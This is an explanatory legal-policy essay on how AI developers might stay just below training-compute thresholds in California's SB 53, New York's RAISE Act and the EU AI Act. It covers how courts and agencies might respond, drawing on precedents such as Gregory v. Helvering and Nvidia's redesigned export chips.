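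The law should also let the agency replace a test entirely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends mechanisms for revising or replacing the metric as well as its value. Leading models now score near the maximum on MMLU, so an agency that could only adjust the passing score would have almost no room left to raise it.

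## How would courts treat developers who stay just below the line?

Courts would mostly leave these developers alone. A developer that trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under a 10^26 threshold, even if it stayed below the line to avoid them. The result could change if the developer disguised one large training run as two smaller ones or lied about its compute. Otherwise, regulators who dislike the outcome have to change the rule, as the US government did in 2023 after Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the export limits.

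Threshold gaming means reducing the compute that counts toward a threshold without reducing the risk. A developer that stays below the threshold by training a smaller, weaker model has probably reduced the risk too, and so is probably not gaming the threshold.

### Getting below the line without a weaker model

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several techniques that developers could use to stay below a compute threshold and collects estimates of how much training compute each one saves.

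| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" | Up to about 10×, and 50× in one case |
| Model expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% |
| More computation per answer | Lets the model work longer on each request | About 100×, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer |
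| Later training | Trains below the line, then trains the same model further | None, but the total may go uncounted |

These estimates are rough. Many of the distillation examples involve small or old models, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure compute savings. They also doubt that developers would rely heavily on longer answers just to avoid a threshold, because each request would then cost more.

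A developer could train a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keep it secret, and sell only a student model distilled from it with a tenth as many operations. Pistillo and Villalobos call the hidden teacher an "incognito" model.

Developers could also stay below the threshold without using less compute. Two related companies could each do part of the training, or a developer could combine several models that are individually below the threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which six openly available models, working together, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark. A developer could also count operations in a way that lowers the total. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which chips do in a single step. Engineers normally count that step as two operations, but SB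 53 doesn't specify this. A developer that counted it as one could report a run of 1.8 × 10^26 as 0.9 × 10^26. A court would probably reject that count because it departs from normal practice, but a clearer statute would settle the point in advance.

### Is anyone doing this?

There is no good evidence that developers are gaming compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos describe potential loopholes but document no case of a developer using one to escape a law. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether training runs cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26.

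Some models are close to the thresholds. Epoch AI lists Yi Lightning and Meta's Llama 3 70B as trained with just under 10^25 operations. But Meta released a model well above 10^25 three months after Llama 3 70B, so it was hardly trying to avoid the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, but smaller runs are cheaper and faster, which is reason enough to prefer them.

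Researchers can detect firms clustering just below other legal limits. Many French labor laws, including the duty to set up a works council, start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) counted 416 French manufacturing firms with 49 employees in 2000 and only 160 with 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor.

Some of the firms that declared 49 employees may have had more. Researchers at the Institut des politiques publiques in Paris compared firms' declared headcounts with payroll records and concluded that much of the clustering came from under-reporting. Compute thresholds also depend on figures that companies supply.

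The same method would work badly for AI at present. France has thousands of firms near the limit, and headcount is a whole number. Only a few dozen models are near either compute threshold, and outside estimates of their compute are often wrong by a factor of two. A model that used 9 × 10^24 operations could be listed at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, so any cluster would be hard to see.

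Developers also have little reason to stay just below the thresholds in current laws. A company that gives up a larger training run to avoid publishing a safety framework probably loses more than it gains. Developers would have a much stronger incentive to stay below a threshold that required a licence or a long wait before release.

### Does foreseeable avoidance make a threshold invalid?

Courts applying rational-basis review almost never strike down a legal threshold merely because regulated parties can stay just below it. The legislature may address one part of a problem at a time, so it can regulate large training runs now and distilled models later, even if it knows that some developers will switch to distillation.

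A challenger's best precedent would be *Moreno*, in which people determined to cheat could get around a food-stamp rule but the very poor could not. If every leading laboratory learned to stay below 10^26 and only inefficient developers remained above it, one of those developers could argue that the law burdened only the developers that posed the least risk. But the rule in *Moreno* also rested on hostility toward a particular group. Without evidence of hostility, a court would probably accept that the threshold still covered some powerful models or deterred developers from training larger ones.

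Avoidance would matter more under a stricter test. If strict scrutiny applied to the duty to publish a framework, a developer could argue that the state had compelled its speech while leaving others an obvious way to avoid the duty. Under the EU's *Arcelor* judgment, lawmakers should review a law's coverage at reasonable intervals, so ignoring widespread avoidance for years would weaken the defense of the threshold. The risk of avoidance can also support a line. In the match-factory case, the Supreme Court of India upheld the cut-off date because it stopped large firms from splitting up to claim the lower tax.

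### Must an agency deal with avoidance first?

A US agency has to consider avoidance if it is an important part of the problem, as it clearly would be for a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos had described the main avoidance techniques by early 2025, and commenters would raise them. An agency that did not address distillation would risk losing under *State Farm*.

*State Farm* involved a form of avoidance, since carmakers planned to comply by installing seat belts that drivers could permanently detach. The agency erred by dropping the rule without first considering how to close that gap. An AI agency that discovered widespread distillation would likewise have to consider a tighter rule before abandoning the threshold.

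In Public Citizen v. FMCSA (2004), the D.C. Circuit reviewed new limits on how long truck drivers could work. Drivers recorded their own hours, and many falsified them. The court struck down the limits mainly because the agency had ignored drivers' health, but it also doubted that the agency had justified its decision not to require electronic recorders. That remark was not part of the holding, but an agency that relied on self-reported compute should still expect a judge to ask why it had not required an independent check.

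The agency doesn't have to stop every form of avoidance. It could explain that distilled models are hard to identify, that developers only have to file a quarterly report, and that it will reconsider after collecting two years of data. Under *WorldCom*, a court would probably accept that explanation if the agency had examined the problem and the evidence supported its choice.

### Nvidia's redesigned chips

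The closest precedent for gaming a compute threshold comes from export controls. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell certain chips to China. Under its main limit for AI chips, a chip needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles.

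Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a slower connection. The company said openly that the new chip met the government's test for sales without a licence. In 2023 it did the same with its more powerful H100, selling a version called the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed, GB/s | Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
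|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The slower connection mattered less than the government had hoped. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s.

On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department announced a new rule that dropped the connection speed from the test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. The department also limited performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, because a buyer could otherwise have matched a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones. Six days later, the government told Nvidia that the new limits applied to its most powerful chips immediately.

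The government does not appear to have penalized Nvidia for selling the A800 and H800 under the old rule. The chips had slower connections that met the published limits, so the sales were lawful. The government responded with a new rule that applied to future sales.

Nvidia then designed another chip around the new limits. The H20 had a processing score of 2,368, just below the new rule's next threshold of 2,400. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, she would "control it the very next day". The government did not tell Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence until April 2025. It did so without first writing a new general limit, and relaxed its position a few months later.

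The department could change its limits after one year, and again by letter, because courts have very little power to review export controls. To make similar changes, an ordinary agency would need a public record and a comment period, and California's legislature would need to pass a new statute. A designation power like the European Commission's offers flexibility similar to the department's, but the EU's courts can review each decision.

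### When can a court look past the number?

In Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial (1986), the Supreme Court ruled on a loophole in a statutory definition. Federal law defined a bank as an institution that both accepted deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. Some companies avoided regulation by doing only one of the two, and became known as "nonbank banks". The Federal Reserve responded by widening its definitions of both activities, citing its authority from Congress to prevent evasion of the law.

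The Court unanimously rejected the new definitions. It held that the power to prevent evasion only let the Federal Reserve enforce the law within its existing limits, and that any gap in the definition was for Congress to fix. Congress did so in 1987. By the same reasoning, neither an agency nor a court could treat a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations as a frontier model just because its developer had deliberately stopped there.

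A court is more willing to intervene when a transaction has no purpose except to fit a legal form. In Gregory v. Helvering (1935), Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she created a new corporation, had the shares moved into it, and dissolved it six days later, which transferred the shares to her. She then sold them and claimed the lower tax due on a corporate reorganization. She had followed the words of the statute exactly. The Supreme Court affirmed that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but it called her plan "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance" and ignored the new corporation.

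Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and transfers it to a company created that week. The company adds 5 × 10^25 more, hands the finished model back and dissolves. A court following *Gregory* could treat the two companies as one developer. The result would be different if an independent firm bought the model, trained it further for its own customers and kept it, because that would be a real business arrangement, even if both firms were glad to stay below the line.

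*Gregory* is a tax case, though, and a judge might hesitate to extend it to a statute that imposes penalties. Legislators can remove the doubt by writing an anti-avoidance clause. American law requires companies to notify the government before mergers above a certain value, which was $126.4 million in 2025. Under a federal rule, authorities must disregard any transaction or device used to avoid the notification and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

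Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million in 2019 to settle a case of this kind. Toshiba needed to sell its medical business quickly in 2016 to improve its accounts. According to the government, Canon paid about $6 billion up front while a company created for the deal temporarily held the voting shares, so that the sale appeared not to need notification yet. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the arrangement.

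In the EU, courts can apply a general principle against abuse of law even if a statute has no anti-abuse clause. The leading case is Emsland-Stärke (C-110/99, 2000). A German company exported potato starch to Switzerland, collected an EU export subsidy, and soon brought the starch back unchanged in the same vehicles. The Court of Justice held that an arrangement is abusive only if it defeats the purpose of the rules despite formal compliance and the company intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for obtaining it.

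The Commission could use this principle against the company that existed for a week. But in Halifax (C-255/02, 2006), a case about value-added tax, the Court of Justice said that a finding of abuse cannot lead to a penalty without a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A court might therefore require a developer to comply from now on but refuse to fine it for the past.

The Digital Markets Act expressly forbids companies to split their services to stay below its user thresholds. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models appear to have no equivalent. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* describes the Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 operations on other criteria. That power partly makes up for the missing clause, because a developer that distilled a very capable model to avoid the threshold could still receive a designation,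 and the Commission wouldn't have to prove a motive.

**False reporting.** A developer whose true total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations has the duties of a frontier developer even if it reports a lower figure. The false figure only makes the violation harder to find. The EU's emissions cases come close to this. In 2020, the Court of Justice ruled on diesel software that recognized official tests and cleaned the exhaust better during them (C-693/18). It held that the software was illegal even if the better cleaning also happened occasionally on the road. The ruling depended on an EU regulation that expressly banned "defeat devices", which the court read broadly. A developer might similarly use software that under-counted operations during an audit. Most AI laws have no specific ban on that, so a prosecutor would have to rely on general rules about false statements.

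SB 53 bans some false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a developer's framework, according to the text published by AGORA. A false compute figure might not fall under the ban. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue would face no civil penalty under SB 53. In New York, a large developer that files false information in its disclosure statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, but a company claiming to be below the line wouldn't file a statement.

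### What each law counts

Legislators can prevent many of these disputes by specifying which operations count. SB 53 adds later training to the original run, so a developer that uses 6 × 10^25 operations for a base run and 5 × 10^25 for later training is covered at 1.1 × 10^26, even though neither run reached the threshold alone. Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether later training counted, which Pistillo and Villalobos treated as a loophole.

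Splitting the work between companies raises a harder question under California's SB 53. The definition of a frontier *model* adds the training runs together, but the definition of a frontier *developer* depends on how much computing power "the person has used". If one company used 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company used 5 × 10^25, neither has used 10^26. SB 53 combines affiliates when it measures revenue but doesn't mention them when it measures compute, which suggests the omission was deliberate.

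A court would have good reason to accept this reading, because it protects a small firm that does a little extra training on someone else's large open model. But it would also protect a large company that split its training between subsidiaries. The state could answer that a parent company had itself "used" all the compute if it planned and paid for the subsidiaries' training runs.

New York's amended RAISE Act offers a partial solution by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert" (New York State Senate, 2026). That definition covers two subsidiaries following one plan, but not an unrelated firm that downloads an open model.

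| Situation | California | New York, as amended | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer trains with 6 × 10^25, then adds 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Above 10^25 after the first run |
| A sister company adds the 5 × 10^25 | Unclear | Probably covered | Above 10^25 after the first run |
| A developer distills its own 2 × 10^26 model into an 8 × 10^24 model | Developer covered, but the student needs no transparency report | Same as California | Student may cross 10^25 if generating its training data took enough compute |
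| A rival distills that model with 8 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Probably below 10^25, but the Commission may designate it |

The third row shows that a hidden teacher doesn't exempt its developer from SB 53. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer must also assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But the public would get no report on the student, which is the model people use.

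The first version of the RAISE Act had a clause that could reach developers who stay just below the line. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted that the clause extended coverage to smaller models but that the law's cost thresholds narrowed that coverage again.

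The clause would have missed most small rivals and mostly covered companies that had already trained large models. Its duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have been far below that threshold. The definition of distillation also required the student to have similar or equivalent abilities to the teacher, so a company could have argued that the clause did not apply because its student was noticeably worse. The cost included only the final training run, not the compute used to generate the examples.

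New York deleted its distillation clause in March 2026, when it adopted California's definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the new text counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so later training can still put a model over the threshold. But counting a student model's training doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher, so the new text doesn't replace the old clause.

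Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to cover distilled models. A law could cover any distilled model (the student) whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could divide the threshold for students by the expected tenfold reduction in compute, which would lower it to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first option is easier to defend in court because it follows from a fact about the teacher. The second depends on the tenfold estimate, and an agency would need much better evidence for that than experiments on small models. Either rule would be hard to apply to a developer that trained on internet text without knowing that some of it came from another company's model.

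They also propose converting heavy computation per answer into an equivalent amount of training computation and adding it to the model's training total. A model trained with 10^24 operations that used 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer would then count as 10^26. Compute thresholds would lose their main advantage, because the developer couldn't know before training whether the law would apply if users can choose how long the model works after its release.

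### Counting in the EU

The EU counts compute cumulatively, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* and the AI Act's preamble both indicate that the count is broad. The preamble includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other methods meant to improve a model's capabilities before release. The Commission's guidelines also treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so a provider can't restart the count by renaming the model.

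*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that developers can't technically isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic examples that end up in the final training data. If a judge accepted this argument, the Commission would have to say how to estimate that compute. But the *Zalando* judgment suggests that a company bears the consequences when its records can't separate what counts toward a threshold from what doesn't.

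Under a separate rule, the guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as its provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. If the company can't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. When the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, drafted the rule in 2025, it knew of no modification large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties, according to Pinsent Masons.

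The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms but leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total, 1.19 × 10^25, is above the 10^25 threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second used less than a third of the original compute. On a simple reading, neither company has the systemic-risk duties. The abuse principle would apply if they had planned this together. Otherwise, the Commission would have to rely on designation or change the guidelines.

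Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a lower cut-off for American law, under which fine-tuning would count once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They based it on scaling data showing that about 14.4% more compute produces a statistically detectable improvement. They wanted to exempt routine fine-tuning, since one website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Unlike SB 53's rule, which has no such margin, their cut-off would let a developer use 9.9 × 10^25 operations on its first run and 1.4 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, a total of 1.13 × 10^26, and stay uncovered.

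### Who checks the number?

Developers report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States under Executive Order 14110 had an independent technical way to verify the reported figures or detect undisclosed training runs.

Cloud providers' billing records are the best evidence available now. They show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But they don't cover companies that own their data centers, and a customer can divide its work among several providers.

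Even complete billing records leave the total open to dispute. Suppose they show that a developer used 60 million chip-hours on chips capable of 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, that would be 2.16 × 10^26 operations. Chips never run at full speed throughout training, so the developer multiplies that figure by the share of peak speed it says it achieved. At 42%, the total is 9.1 × 10^25, and at 47% it is 1.02 × 10^26. An attorney general would need the developer's internal logs to prove which percentage was right.

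Other methods are less precise or years from being ready. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training in a cooperative data center with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company trying to hide its training. Power meters can reveal a large cluster but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Counters built into chips could measure operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has some for debugging, but a determined owner could get around them. Secure counters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread.

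The EU has the strongest legal tools for checking on developers. The Commission can now demand documents and obtain access to models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has mostly preferred informal talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those talks fall short.

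California relies more on insiders. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report violations, and an engineer who worked on a hidden training run would know its approximate size. New York's law has no such provision, but its new office can write additional reporting rules and could require covered developers to file their compute totals. A company that claimed to be below 10^26 would object that the office had no authority over it, so the office might have to prove the company's total before it could ask for the records.
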